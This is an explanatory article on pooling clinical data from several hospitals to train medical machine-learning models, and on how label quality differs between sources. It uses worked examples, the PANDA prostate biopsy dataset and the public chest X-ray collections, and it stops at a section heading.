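# Pooled multi-site clinical data and unequal label quality across sources

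## Pooled clinical data and the labels it carries

Pooled clinical data are medical records, scans or test results that researchers have merged from several hospitals, devices or annotation teams into one dataset. Developers use them to train machine-learning models that detect disease, outline tumours or predict how a patient will fare. The models learn from labels, which are the answers a person or program has assigned to each scan or record, such as "pneumonia" or "died in intensive care". Hospitals differ in how often their labels are right, but ordinary training gives every label the same weight, whether it came from a panel of specialists or from software that extracted it from a written report.

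A model trained on pooled clinical data can repeat one hospital's labeling errors on patients everywhere, but it can also be better than any model a single hospital could have built alone. Much of the research on pooled data is about how to predict which will happen and how to handle sources with unreliable labels.

### Why hospitals merge their data

The need for pooling is clearest in rare diseases. Glioblastoma is the most common malignant tumour to start in the brain, yet it develops in only about 3 people in 100,000, so no single site can collect a large and varied set of scans. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, used scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. The scans were never gathered in one place, because the team used federated learning, in which each hospital (a "client") keeps its own data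 and sends out only updates to a shared model. The starting model had been trained on 231 cases from 16 sites. At six sites that took no part in training, the final model outlined tumours 15 to 27 percent better than the starting model, depending on the part of the tumour.

Children's medicine has the same difficulty in many forms. *Essential Concepts in Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for paediatric providers, gives the example of tetralogy of Fallot, a heart defect found in fewer than one in 2,000 newborns in the United States. Molecular profiling is also dividing common cancers into rare ones. *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models* describes how it has made lung cancer more like a collection of smaller diseases.

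Small hospitals can lack data even for common conditions. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, point out that one site may have too few positive cases, or too few patients from some demographic group, and that borrowing data from other hospitals is often the easiest way to get more. Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, predicted deaths in intensive care at a university hospital in Dresden, with and without 55,832 extra samples from MIMIC-IV, a public American database. The American data helped a logistic regression only until Dresden had about 500 samples of its own. The threshold was about 1,250 samples for a more flexible additive model and about 4,250 for gradient-boosted trees. Past those thresholds, the models did better with the Dresden data alone. The study covers only one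 pair of hospitals, on two continents, so the exact thresholds probably don't carry over to other pairs.

Another reason to pool data is variety. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025), in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, note that models perform worse in unfamiliar hospitals with different scanners and patients, and that varied training data can partly fix this. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* provides a small test of the idea. A model trained on data from two Dutch hospitals did as well at each as that hospital's own model. At a third hospital, its AUC (a measure explained below) was 5.4 points lower than the local model's, while the two single-hospital models were 6.0 and 6.8 points lower. Pooling helped on average, but the gain was small compared with the spread between test runs, which was about two points.

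### What one example contains

An example in a pooled dataset has three parts: an input, a label and a source. The input $x$ is what the model will see in use, such as a chest X-ray, a heart trace or a table of blood values. The label may be a yes-or-no diagnosis, a tumour outline or a later event such as a relapse. The source $s$ is the hospital, device, dataset or annotation team that the example and its label came from. Here $y$ is the correct label and $\tilde y$ is the recorded label, which is the only one the dataset holds.

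A record's source can predict its label. In *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, Schuler and Schuler (2026) trained a neural network to separate mutant mice from controls, using skull scans pooled from 23 studies. It reached 87.2 percent accuracy. A classifier that knew only which study each skull came from reached 87.4 percent, because most studies had contributed mostly mutants or only controls. Pooled hospital data could have the same structure. Schuler and Schuler want curators to publish a table of which source supplied which labels, which is possible only if the source column has been kept.

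### Label noise and the reference standard

A label can be judged wrong only by comparing it with a reference standard, the procedure a study uses to define the correct label. *Deep learning workflow in radiology* lists the usual choices: examination of tissue under the microscope, a follow-up visit, a different kind of scan, or the patient's eventual outcome. When the standard relies on human readers, researchers also have to decide how many to use and who resolves disagreements.

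Label noise is the difference between the recorded labels and the labels that the reference standard would give. In *Deep learning with noisy labels in medical prediction problems*, Wei, Deng and colleagues (2024) distinguish it from feature noise, which affects the input. A blurred scan has noisy features even if its diagnosis is right, but its label is noisy only if the diagnosis is wrong. Their review of 60 papers reports that variability within and between expert readers ranges from 5 to 40 percent, depending on the specialty and the dataset. These figures give a sense of scale, but they are not error rates, because disagreement between two radiologists doesn't by itself show which of them is wrong.

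The standard used to judge labels can itself be unreliable. Surgery, with or without a tissue examination, has long been the standard for diagnosing endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the womb's lining grows elsewhere. *The problem with the 'truth'* argues that both have known limits and that clinicians currently lack a clear gold standard. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, describes a related fairness problem, in which a model can look inaccurate for a group of patients only because doctors had underdiagnosed that group. Any statement about label noise is therefore relative to a named standard. A hospital may also follow its own consistent rule for what counts as a finding or where a tumour's edge lies. Such an annotation convention can differ from another hospital's without being a mistake.

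For a yes-or-no label, two numbers describe how reliable a source is:

$$Se_s = P(\tilde y = 1 \mid y = 1, s), \qquad Sp_s = P(\tilde y = 0 \mid y = 0, s)$$

Label sensitivity, $Se_s$, is the share of truly positive cases that source $s$ labels positive. Label specificity, $Sp_s$, is the share of truly negative cases that it labels negative. Doctors also use these terms for diagnostic tests, and AI papers use them for models, but here they describe the labels themselves. If either differs between sources, the pool has source-dependent label noise.

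With more than two classes, the same information forms a transition matrix. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) defines the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ as the probability that a case of true class $i$ carries the recorded label $j$. Using a single matrix per source is a simplification because it assumes every patient in a class has the same chance of a wrong label. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) calls this class-conditional noise. Instance-dependent noise, where the chance also varies with the input, is more realistic but much harder to estimate. For example, readers might miss small tumours more often than large ones.

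### Two hospitals

A made-up pair of hospitals makes these quantities concrete, and will serve again in later sections. At both hospital A and hospital B, 20 percent of patients truly have the disease. Both have a label specificity of 0.98, so they rarely call a healthy patient ill. Label sensitivity is where they part: 0.95 at A and 0.60 at B. With $\pi$ for the true prevalence, the share of patients whom a hospital records as positive is

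$$\pi \, Se_s + (1-\pi)(1 - Sp_s)$$

This gives $0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.02 = 20.6$ percent at A, and $0.2 \times 0.60 + 0.8 \times 0.02 = 13.6$ percent at B. In patients, per thousand:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 200 | 200 |
| Ill and labelled positive | 190 | 120 |
| Ill but labelled negative | 10 | 80 |
| Healthy but labelled positive | 16 | 16 |
| Recorded as positive | 206 | 136 |
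| Wrong labels in all | 26 | 96 |

Someone who saw only the recorded labels would find less disease at B and might conclude that B has healthier patients, which the labels alone can't rule out.

Hospital B's labels are poor but still informative. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the error rate among truly positive cases and the error rate among truly negative cases to add up to less than 1 for labels to stay informative. They add up to 0.07 at Hospital A and 0.42 at Hospital B. At exactly 1, ill and healthy patients would be equally likely to get a positive label, so a model could learn nothing from it.

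### The pooled objective

Pooled training means training one model on the merged data, with each example counted equally. Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the probability of disease that a model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ assigns to input $x$, and let $\ell$ be a loss, a penalty that grows as this probability moves away from the recorded label. With $N$ examples in all, of which $n_s$ come from source $s$, training looks for

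$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), \tilde y_i\big) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{s} \frac{n_s}{N}\, L_s(\theta)$$

where $L_s(\theta)$ is the average loss on the data of source $s$. The right-hand side is the same sum with the examples grouped by source. It shows that each source does have a weight, a number that sets how strongly its data influence training, and that this weight is simply its share of the examples. Nothing in the formula refers to quality. If hospital B sends twice as many patients as hospital A, B's labels get twice the say. Shen and colleagues describe the training data in the same way, as a mixture of sources in proportion to their sizes, so that a small dataset close to the target patients can end up swamped by a large one that resembles them less.

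The equal-reliability assumption is easier to see in terms of probability. The usual loss for yes-or-no labels is the cross-entropy, and minimising it amounts to choosing the $\theta$ under which the recorded labels are most probable. That calculation uses one probability, $f_\theta(x)$, for the label of a patient with input $x$, whichever hospital supplied it. But suppose $p(x)$ is the true probability of disease. Then the probability of a positive label at source $s$ is

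$$P(\tilde y = 1 \mid x, s) = Se_s\, p(x) + (1 - Sp_s)\,(1 - p(x))$$

For a patient who certainly has the disease, this comes to 0.95 at A and 0.60 at B, and a single number cannot equal both. The pooled objective therefore describes the labels correctly only if $Se_s$ and $Sp_s$ are the same at every hospital. Even then, the labels can be inaccurate. If every hospital had a sensitivity of 0.60, the formula would fit the labels, but the model would learn to underestimate disease.

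### What the source adds

Capstick, Palermo and colleagues (2022), in *Training Neural Networks on Data Sources with Unknown Reliability*, have a neat example of what training throws away when it ignores $s$. Take ten sources of equal size. Nine are clean, and in the remaining one every example has a 50 percent chance of being bad. For an example drawn at random from the pool,

$$P(\text{bad}) = 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$$

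An example known to come from the faulty source has a 0.5 probability of being mislabeled, while the probability for any other source is zero. Suppose a pool of 10,000 examples contains roughly 500 mislabeled ones. If the source of each example is recorded, a search for them only has to cover the 1,000 examples from the faulty source, about half of which are mislabeled. Otherwise, it has to cover the whole pool.

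The two hospitals are a milder and more realistic example. Suppose each contributes a thousand patients. In the merged data, 5.4 percent of negative labels belong to patients who have the disease, but the rate is 1.3 percent for hospital A and 9.3 percent for hospital B. Error rates for positive labels differ less, at 7.8 percent for A and 11.8 percent for B, so knowing the source mostly helps identify which negative labels are less reliable.

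The example from Capstick and colleagues assumes that the noise rate of the bad source is known. In practice someone has to estimate it, as their training method tries to do from the losses. The sources also have to differ in how noisy they are. As they acknowledge, if all ten were equally noisy, knowing the source would add nothing. They also assume that clean data from every source would follow the same distribution. They warn that what looks like noise may instead come from patients in a minority group. A source with many such patients could then look unreliable even if its labels are correct.

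### Measures of performance and agreement

AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC) is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, though many papers multiply it by 100 and report points. Bohlen and colleagues chose AUC because it needs no decision threshold and can be compared between hospitals with different rates of disease. But it depends only on how a model ranks patients, so halving every patient's predicted risk doesn't change it.

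Dice overlap measures how closely a model's outline matches the reference outline. It is twice the area (or volume) the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas (or volumes), and it ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. If both outlines cover 100 pixels and share 80 of them, the Dice overlap is 0.8.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

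$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater had assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Hospital B's labels agree with the truth for 90.4 percent of patients, but its kappa is only 0.66 because most patients are healthy and chance alone would yield 71.8 percent agreement. Hospital A's kappa is 0.92. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two raters by averaging the agreement over all pairs of ratings on each case.

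Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among defined groups, for example diseased patients from one hospital. An average can hide failures. In the tumour-outlining competition that Zenk and colleagues ran across 32 institutions, the top-ranked model had a good average Dice overlap but still failed on individual cases. Similarly, if we score hospital B's labels as if they were a model's predictions, with diseased and healthy patients as the groups, their overall accuracy is 90.4 percent but their worst-group accuracy is 60 percent.

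## Why hospitals, devices and annotation teams produce labels of different quality

In the made-up example, hospital B's labels miss 40 percent of ill patients and hospital A's miss 5 percent. Gaps like this can arise at any step between the patient and the dataset, and different causes produce different kinds of error. A model trained on many examples can largely average out random errors, which follow no pattern in the patients or the images, if they occur in both directions. Systematic errors affect a particular kind of case in the same way each time. A model learns these errors along with the correct medical patterns, and more data from the same source doesn't correct them.

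### Two ways to grade a prostate biopsy

PANDA (Prostate cANcer graDe Assessment) is a public collection of 10,616 digitised prostate biopsies, assembled for a competition in 2020. Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands supplied 5,160 and Karolinska Institutet in Sweden supplied 5,456. Each slide has a grade from 0 (no cancer) to 5 (the most aggressive). Pathologists work out the grade from Gleason patterns, which describe how the tumour's glands have grown. Grades 2 and 3 differ only in how much of the tumour shows pattern 4, so two careful pathologists can easily grade the same slide differently.

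In *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) took the Dutch training labels from routine pathology reports, whereas a single specialist, Lars Egevad, graded the Swedish biopsies. According to *Label Distribution Learning for Automatic Cancer Grading*, trained students at Radboud labelled each slide from these reports, and this may have made the Dutch labels less consistent.

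Bulten, Pinckaers and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies using Deep Learning*, measured the quality of such labels in an earlier Radboud collection of 5,834 biopsies. One slide could hold up to six biopsies, and some reports were too brief or inconsistent to show which biopsy a score belonged to. To check the labels, the team applied the same procedure to its test biopsies, whose grades three specialists had agreed on. The two grades matched in 72.0 percent of cases, and the quadratically weighted kappa was 0.853. This version of Cohen's kappa counts a miss by two grades four times as much as a miss by one, so most of the wrong grades were probably not far off.

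A model trained on these labels reached a kappa of 0.918 with the specialists, higher than the labels did. This would be expected if many of the label errors were random. The training procedure probably helped too, since it began with biopsies that showed a single Gleason pattern and later removed annotations that clearly contradicted the reports.

Karolinska's researchers used a single grader, Egevad, to avoid giving the model conflicting labels for the same tissue patterns, as Ström, Kartasalo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Pathologist-Level Grading of Prostate Biopsies with Artificial Intelligence*. On 87 biopsies graded by a panel of 23 international experts, Egevad's average kappa with the other pathologists was 0.73, the highest on the panel; the lowest was 0.60. (This kappa uses linear weights, so it isn't comparable with Radboud's 0.853.) A single grader gives consistent labels,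 but any personal habit, such as a readiness to see pattern 4, affects the whole Swedish half of the data. In the PANDA paper, Bulten and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms could learn the grading habits of particular pathologists.

Labels from routine reports depend instead on which pathologist read the biopsy, and pathologists' grading varies a lot. In the 2019 Radboud study, Bulten and colleagues asked 13 pathologists and two trainees from ten countries to grade the same 100 biopsies. Their kappas against the specialists' consensus ranged from 0.473 to 0.947. Specialisation may explain part of this variation. *A deep learning system for prostate cancer diagnosis and grading* reports a kappa of 0.89 between two urological pathologists and 0.69 between two general pathologists, but only 0.50 to 0.59 when a urological pathologist was compared with a general one. Four readers are too few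 to establish the effect of specialisation, and expertise doesn't guarantee agreement, since 11 intensive care consultants also labelled the same cases differently.

The grades in PANDA also differ between the hospitals for a reason unrelated to label quality. At Karolinska, 35 percent of slides are cancer-free and 5 percent are grade 5, while both shares are 19 percent at Radboud. Staff had sampled reports evenly across Gleason scores for the earlier Radboud collection, which would produce a flat mix like this. Karolinska's earlier collection came mainly from a screening study of men aged 50 to 69. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts* (2024) adjusts for the difference by using subsets with equal numbers of every grade, which left 3,996 slides from Radboud and 1,506 from Karolinska.

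### Cleaning and regrading the biopsies

Several leading PANDA teams assumed that some labels were wrong and cleaned them automatically. The winners, yukkyo and kentaroy47, published their steps in *kaggle-panda-1st-place-solution*. They divided the slides into five parts and trained each model on four of them, so every slide received a prediction from a model that hadn't seen its label. They used these predictions to remove slides with suspect labels, then trained new models on the rest. One of their cleaned lists dropped 20 percent of the Radboud labels, and its file name suggests they used separate cut-offs for the two hospitals.

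Other researchers have reused such lists to remove slides. *PANDA (Prostate cANcer graDe Assessment)*, a documentation page for users of the dataset, follows the sixth-place team and cuts the 10,616 slides to 9,555, a loss of 10 percent. Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, used a list from the winning team and dropped only 603 slides, or 5.7 percent. That can't be the winners' stricter list, which would remove a fifth of the Radboud slides, more than a thousand from that site alone.

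The lists therefore disagree even about how many labels are bad. Each list records where one team's models disagreed with the labels, so it can also exclude a correct label on an unusual tumour. The test slides used in both the documentation page and Tchokponhoue and colleagues come from the cleaned set, so the test largely omits cases where earlier models disagreed with the pathologists' labels. Scores are therefore likely to look better than they would on all slides.

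The pooled PANDA labels were flawed but good enough to train strong models. Bulten and colleagues tested 15 of the competition's algorithms on new biopsies graded by specialists. The average weighted kappa was 0.931 on biopsies from the two training hospitals, 0.862 on an American set and 0.868 on another Swedish set. These scores are for whole systems, most of which averaged several models, so they don't show how much the label cleaning contributed.

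In *PANDA-PLUS*, Hopson, Mildon and colleagues (2025) at Brigham Young University regraded 546 of the slides by hand, labelling individual pixels. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) describes the work, which took about three years. Trained pre-medical undergraduates assigned a pattern to every gland under the supervision of senior reviewers, and one pathologist with more than 30 years of experience made the final check.

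The new grades were consistently lower than the originals, and the disagreement was greatest at the high grades. Purely random errors in the old labels wouldn't produce such a steady shift across the scale, so at least part of the difference looks systematic. Hopson and colleagues see signs of grading errors in PANDA and recommend replacing its labels with their own annotations. But they also found that a single rater's grades could change with the level of detail of the annotation. Some of the shift could therefore come from measuring each gland instead of estimating proportions by eye, as the original pathologists had. One pathologist made the final decision on the new labels, as with the Swedish ones, so that person's grading habits could also contribute to the shift.

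### Labels that software extracts from reports

Hand-labelling hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays is too expensive for most projects, so the builders of the large public collections used software to read the radiologists' reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, compare four of these collections:

| Collection | Where the images come from | Images | How the labels were made |
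|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 377,110 | CheXpert labeller, a set of text rules |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 224,316 | CheXpert labeller |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 | NegBio, another text-mining system |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Spain | 160,868 | Neural network reading Spanish reports, with 27 percent reviewed by hand |

Negation is one of the main weaknesses of software that labels images from their radiology reports. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a MIMIC-CXR report on an X-ray taken to check for pneumonia. The radiologist wrote that nothing suggested pneumonia, but the CheXpert labeller marked the image as positive for it.

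Software that extracts labels from radiology reports can make systematic errors, because the same wording can trigger the same mistake again. The number of errors also depends on how a hospital writes its reports. If one hospital's reports always open with the suspected diagnosis and another's don't, the same software could produce more false positives at the first, even if the radiologists at both are equally good.

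Labels also differ because datasets handle uncertain wording differently. A radiologist may write that an effusion (fluid around the lung) can't be excluded. CheXpert keeps such findings in a separate "uncertain" category, while ChestX-ray14 often labels them yes or no. The same sentence can therefore produce different labels in the two datasets even when both labeling programs work as intended. Once the datasets are merged, this difference in annotation convention looks just like label noise.

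The software also gives every image in an examination the same labels, based on the report. MIMIC-CXR has 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations, or about 1.7 per examination. If a small abnormality shows up only in the side view, the front view still gets a positive label.

In a study by Rafferty and Rajan, two board-certified radiologists checked a subset of the MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert labels and disagreed substantially with them. Humans checked only about a quarter of the labels in PadChest. A developer who treats PadChest as one source will miss this difference, so it helps to record the labelling method as well as the hospital.

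### Different lists of findings

Two teams can read an X-ray equally well and still produce incompatible labels if they use different lists of possible findings (schemas). *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment* (Abdalla and Fine, 2023) compared the lists used by CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and a commercial classifier, and found less than 50 percent agreement between them. CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 each have 14 entries, but only seven match closely by name, so the two lists share a third of their 21 distinct entries.

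A developer who merges the two datasets has to decide what to do with the labels they don't share. For example, ChestX-ray14 has a label called "infiltration", and CheXpert has a broader one called "lung opacity". Treating them as the same finding creates systematic errors wherever their meanings differ, while dropping them throws away data. People who download a public dataset may not know they face this choice. In Health Imaging's *Publicly available imaging datasets may not be as reliable as radiologists think*, the researcher Luke Oakden-Rayner blames major problems in public datasets on a disconnect between how people develop them and how others use them.

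PANDA also has a schema mismatch. Besides grades, it includes masks, images that mark the type of tissue at each point of a slide. Radboud's masks distinguish Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5, while Karolinska's only distinguish cancer from benign tissue. To use both, Tchokponhoue and colleagues reduced them to tumour and non-tumour, which discarded Radboud's extra detail.

Even with a shared list, the "gold" labels used for testing depend on who is on the panel. Abdalla and Fine studied this using the readings in *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations (8 radiologists, 500 images, 14 classes)* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019). They simulated many sets of gold labels, each from the majority vote of five of the eight readers. There are 56 possible panels of five, and any two share at least two readers, so the simulation probably understates how much the labels would change with an entirely new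 panel.

### Findings that a hospital never recorded

A heart centre may record whether each scan shows an enlarged heart but never whether it shows pneumonia. *One Round Is All You Need* (Mahanipour and Khamfroush, 2026) points out that developers typically treat such missing labels as negatives when they train a joint model. This wrongly labels every pneumonia patient from the heart centre as negative for pneumonia.

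The formulas for label quality show how damaging this can be. Suppose hospital A merges its data with those of a hospital C, which has the same number of patients and the same rate of disease but never recorded it. With blanks counted as negatives, C has a label sensitivity of 0 and a label specificity of 1. Its two error rates add up to exactly 1, the point at which labels carry no information at all. For a patient who certainly has the disease, the chance of a positive label in the merged data is

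$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.475$$

A model that fits these labels perfectly but can't identify which hospital a scan came from would give even the clearest case a probability below 0.5. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it would miss every ill patient. Someone who checked only the AUC wouldn't notice the problem, because the AUC could still be excellent: healthy patients would get a probability of only 0.01, so ill patients would still rank above them.

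The remedy is simple if the developers know which findings each hospital recorded. For each finding, Mahanipour and Khamfroush fit the model only on data from hospitals that labelled it. In an optional second round, the resulting model's confident predictions fill in missing labels. They tested the method on ChestX-ray14 by hiding some labels from each simulated hospital. The method beat FedMLP, an earlier method for the same problem, by up to 18.44 points of balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) and up to 13.24 points of AUC.

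FedMLP also tries to handle missing labels, so these gains don't measure the harm done by counting blanks as negatives. The experiment leaves out a difficulty of merging real datasets, where a blank may mean either that a doctor looked and saw nothing or that nobody looked.

### Where to draw the edge

Outlines add another source of variation because annotators must decide where a tumour ends as well as whether it is there. On prostate MRI, the Dice overlap between readers' outlines of the same lesion can be as low as about 0.4. One multi-site prostate MRI model was designed to address this problem.

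Such a low figure doesn't have to mean that anyone made a mistake. Imagine a round lesion 10 mm across. One team follows its visible edge, while the other habitually adds a 3 mm margin to catch tumour cells that the scan doesn't show. The first outline is a sphere with a radius of 5 mm and the second has a radius of 8 mm, so their Dice overlap is

$$\frac{2 \times 5^3}{5^3 + 8^3} = \frac{250}{637} \approx 0.39$$

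The teams agree about where the lesion is but differ in the margin they draw around it. This difference gives a Dice overlap of 0.73 for a lesion 30 mm across, and it matters most for small lesions. Within one hospital, the margin is consistent and may be harmless. In a pooled dataset, the model is trained on two different outlines for the same kind of image and is likely to learn a boundary somewhere between them.

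The Radboud and Karolinska groups marked tumour differently in their earlier work. At Karolinska, Egevad marked cancerous areas with a pen, and Ström and colleagues list as their study's main limitation that these areas could include benign glands. At Radboud, software first outlined the tumour roughly, and a second program then removed everything except epithelium, the tissue in which these cancers arise. If PANDA's masks follow the same practices, "tumour" covers a wider area in the Swedish slides than in the Dutch ones, even after both sets of masks are reduced to two classes.

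### Readings that start from a computer's suggestion

Hospitals often label electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) with the help of software, which proposes a diagnosis that a doctor accepts or corrects. In manual labelling, the doctor starts from the trace alone. Doctors can make mistakes either way, but those using the software are more likely to repeat its mistakes, and hospitals with the same software may then share them. Agreement between two such hospitals would be weak evidence that their labels are right.

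Published studies often make it hard to tell which method produced the labels. The review *AI-Driven Real-Time Monitoring of Cardiovascular Conditions With Wearable Devices* found that some studies reported annotation by cardiologists without details of the protocol, such as how well the annotators agreed. It also criticises studies that trained on public ECG data and then monitored their own participants without examining differences in labelling between the two. In one of these studies, the training data came from a hospital and the participants wore the device at home.

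Computer assistance can also involve several stages. In the 2019 Radboud study, a first model produced the detailed gland annotations used to train the final model, so any error that didn't contradict a report could enter the training data.

### Faults in the image and its metadata

Some faults cause feature noise, which damages the input but not the label. Examples include blur and errors in the metadata, the tags that record facts such as the body part and the direction of the X-ray beam.

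Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Detection and Correction of DICOM Label Discrepancies*, searched 2,486,502 chest X-rays for labeling faults. (DICOM is the standard file format for medical images.) They found 46,512 side views (1.87 percent of the total) tagged as front views. Another 397,384 images (15.98 percent) had undergone contrast enhancement that no tag recorded. Only 1,782 images were duplicates. The contrast figure is less certain than the others because the team compared similar images from the same examination and assumed that the noisier one was processed.

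Wrong tags matter most when developers use them to choose their data. Rafferty and Rajan kept only X-rays taken with the beam passing from back to front, so that the angle wouldn't distort their comparison of datasets. Errors in the view tag would let unsuitable images through this filter. Undocumented processing has a subtler effect, because a model can tell hospitals apart by image contrast if one enhances its images and another doesn't.

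Software can find many of these errors. AlphaGalileo's *Automatic label checking* describes two programs from Osaka Metropolitan University. One identifies the body part in an X-ray with 98.5 percent accuracy, and the other identifies the direction of a chest X-ray with 98.5 percent accuracy and its rotation with 99.3 percent. Because wrong tags are rare, even a checker this accurate can raise many false alarms. If 1.87 percent of tags were wrong and a checker were right 98.5 percent of the time for both good and bad tags, only about 56 percent of its warnings would be correct, so someone would still have to look at the flagged images.

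A bad input can lead to a bad label, because a pathologist who can't see a slide properly is more likely to misgrade it. The 2019 Radboud team scanned 1,410 slides and excluded 167, some because they were out of focus and others because the report was inconclusive or didn't match the tissue. A hospital that skips this screening would add both bad images and bad labels to the pool.

Most of the causes in the table below are at least partly systematic.

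| Cause | Kind of error | Random or systematic |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts copy grades from routine reports | Wrong grade, or a grade attached to the wrong biopsy | Largely random |
| One specialist grades every case | A personal threshold applied throughout | Systematic |
| Software extracts labels from reports | Ruled-out or uncertain findings recorded as present | Systematic, and dependent on a hospital's wording |
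| Sources use different lists of findings | Categories that don't match after merging | Systematic |
| A hospital never recorded a finding | False negatives for every patient who has it | Systematic |
| Teams outline lesions differently | Outlines consistently wider or tighter than another team's | Systematic between teams, partly random within one |
| Readers start from a computer's suggestion | Software mistakes that the reader doesn't correct | Mostly systematic |
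| Device faults and signal noise | Damaged input, usually with the label intact | Random if occasional, systematic if tied to one device |
| Wrong or missing image metadata | Wrong view or body part, or unrecorded processing | Random for typing slips, systematic for a site's routine processing |

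## Telling wrong labels from different conventions and harder patients

If one hospital's labels differ from those at other hospitals, its readers may be making mistakes, consistently following a different rule, seeing a different mix of patients, or working with cases that are harder to diagnose. These four causes can look the same in a pooled dataset, but each calls for a different response.

### Four kinds of difference

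Random error comes from tiredness, haste and slips, and extra data or a second reading can reduce its effect. Ding, Pereira and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models*, studied 78,278 30-second recordings from pulse sensors, each labelled as good or bad quality. In some runs they flipped labels at random to imitate fatigue, and in others they flipped labels from only one class to imitate an annotator's bias. With fewer than 10,000 flipped labels, a neural network tolerated the random errors better than the one-sided ones.

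A local convention may have a good reason. *Deep learning for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis via chest radiography* (2021) reports that radiologists in India were generally more specific and less sensitive than those in the United States. Tuberculosis is common in India, so radiologists there may call fewer X-rays positive to avoid sending too many people for tests, whereas American radiologists try to catch every case before it spreads. The radiologists' results lay close to the AI model's ROC curve, which plots the model's sensitivity against its false-positive rate as the threshold changes. This suggests that the radiologists differed more in where they set the threshold than in skill. Country doesn't explain all of the variation, though, because sensitivity among the nine radiologists in India alone ranged from 69 to 87 percent.

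Hospitals with different patients can have different rates of disease even if every label is right. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, give the example of brain scans, where older patients really have more Alzheimer's disease. Forcing a model to ignore age would make its predictions worse. They contrast this with a skin clinic that some racial groups find harder to reach, so the recorded rates of disease are distorted. A developer should correct that distortion if the model will serve patients who don't face the same barrier.

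Harder or rarer cases have correct labels but unusual inputs. In another example from Jones and colleagues, doctors in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease, so the same disease looks different on the scans. A model needs more of these cases, but many noise filters remove them because they treat a high loss as a sign of a wrong label. *FedRG* (2026) points out that such filters can discard hard, correctly labelled examples and keep wrong labels the model has memorised.

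A remedy that suits one kind of difference can do harm if the real cause is another:

| Suspected cause | Usual remedy | Harm if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Add data, take repeat readings or discount doubtful labels | Discounting removes correct labels on hard cases |
| Local convention | Convert the labels to a common rule, or relabel | If the patients are really healthier, conversion invents disease |
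| Different patients | Keep the difference and adjust predicted risks to the hospital where the model will be used | If the hospital was missing cases, the model treats its low rate as real |
| Harder or rarer cases | Keep them, collect more or give them extra weight | If the labels are wrong, extra weight amplifies the errors |

Mahanipour and Khamfroush ran into this problem when they compared their method for handling unrecorded findings with FedNoRo, which uses training losses to detect hospitals with noisy labels and gives them less weight. Every hospital left out some findings, so there were no clean hospitals to compare the others with. They had to drop the detection step and use the rest of FedNoRo.

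### Why the recorded labels can't settle it

Hospital B from the earlier example records 13.6 percent of its patients as positive. If $q$ is the recorded share, rearranging the formula for it gives the true prevalence:

$$\pi = \frac{q - (1 - Sp_s)}{Se_s + Sp_s - 1}$$

If the label specificity is 0.98 and the label sensitivity is 0.60, the prevalence is $0.116 / 0.58 = 20$ percent. If the sensitivity is 0.95, the prevalence is $0.116 / 0.93$, or about 12.5 percent. The same records therefore fit both a hospital that misses two in five ill patients and a hospital whose readers are as good as A's but whose patients are healthier. Every sensitivity in between also fits, with its own prevalence. One equation can't determine the three unknowns (prevalence, sensitivity and specificity), and data on more patients from B would only make the estimate of $q$ more precise.

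Even if hospital B's sensitivity really is 0.60, the cause may be harder patients or a stricter definition of illness rather than careless readers. Suppose half of B's ill patients have obvious disease, which its readers catch 95 percent of the time, and half have early disease, which they catch 25 percent of the time. The average is 0.60, and hospital A's readers might do no better with the same patients. Or B may be missing nobody by its own rule, because that rule doesn't count 40 percent of the patients whom A would call ill.

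In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), one of the three hospital systems had an extremely high rate of pneumonia on its chest X-rays. The researchers attributed this to both different patients and different thresholds for reporting a finding. They thought either could produce large differences between datasets, but the labels weren't enough to tell how much each had contributed.

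The same ambiguity arises when one hospital's records change over time. *Diagnosing sepsis is subjective and highly variable*, a survey of intensive care doctors, warns that financial penalties can make hospitals apply subjective criteria more strictly. Recorded cases then fall even if the number of ill patients stays the same, as earlier studies found for pneumonia in ventilated patients.

### Information that separates the explanations

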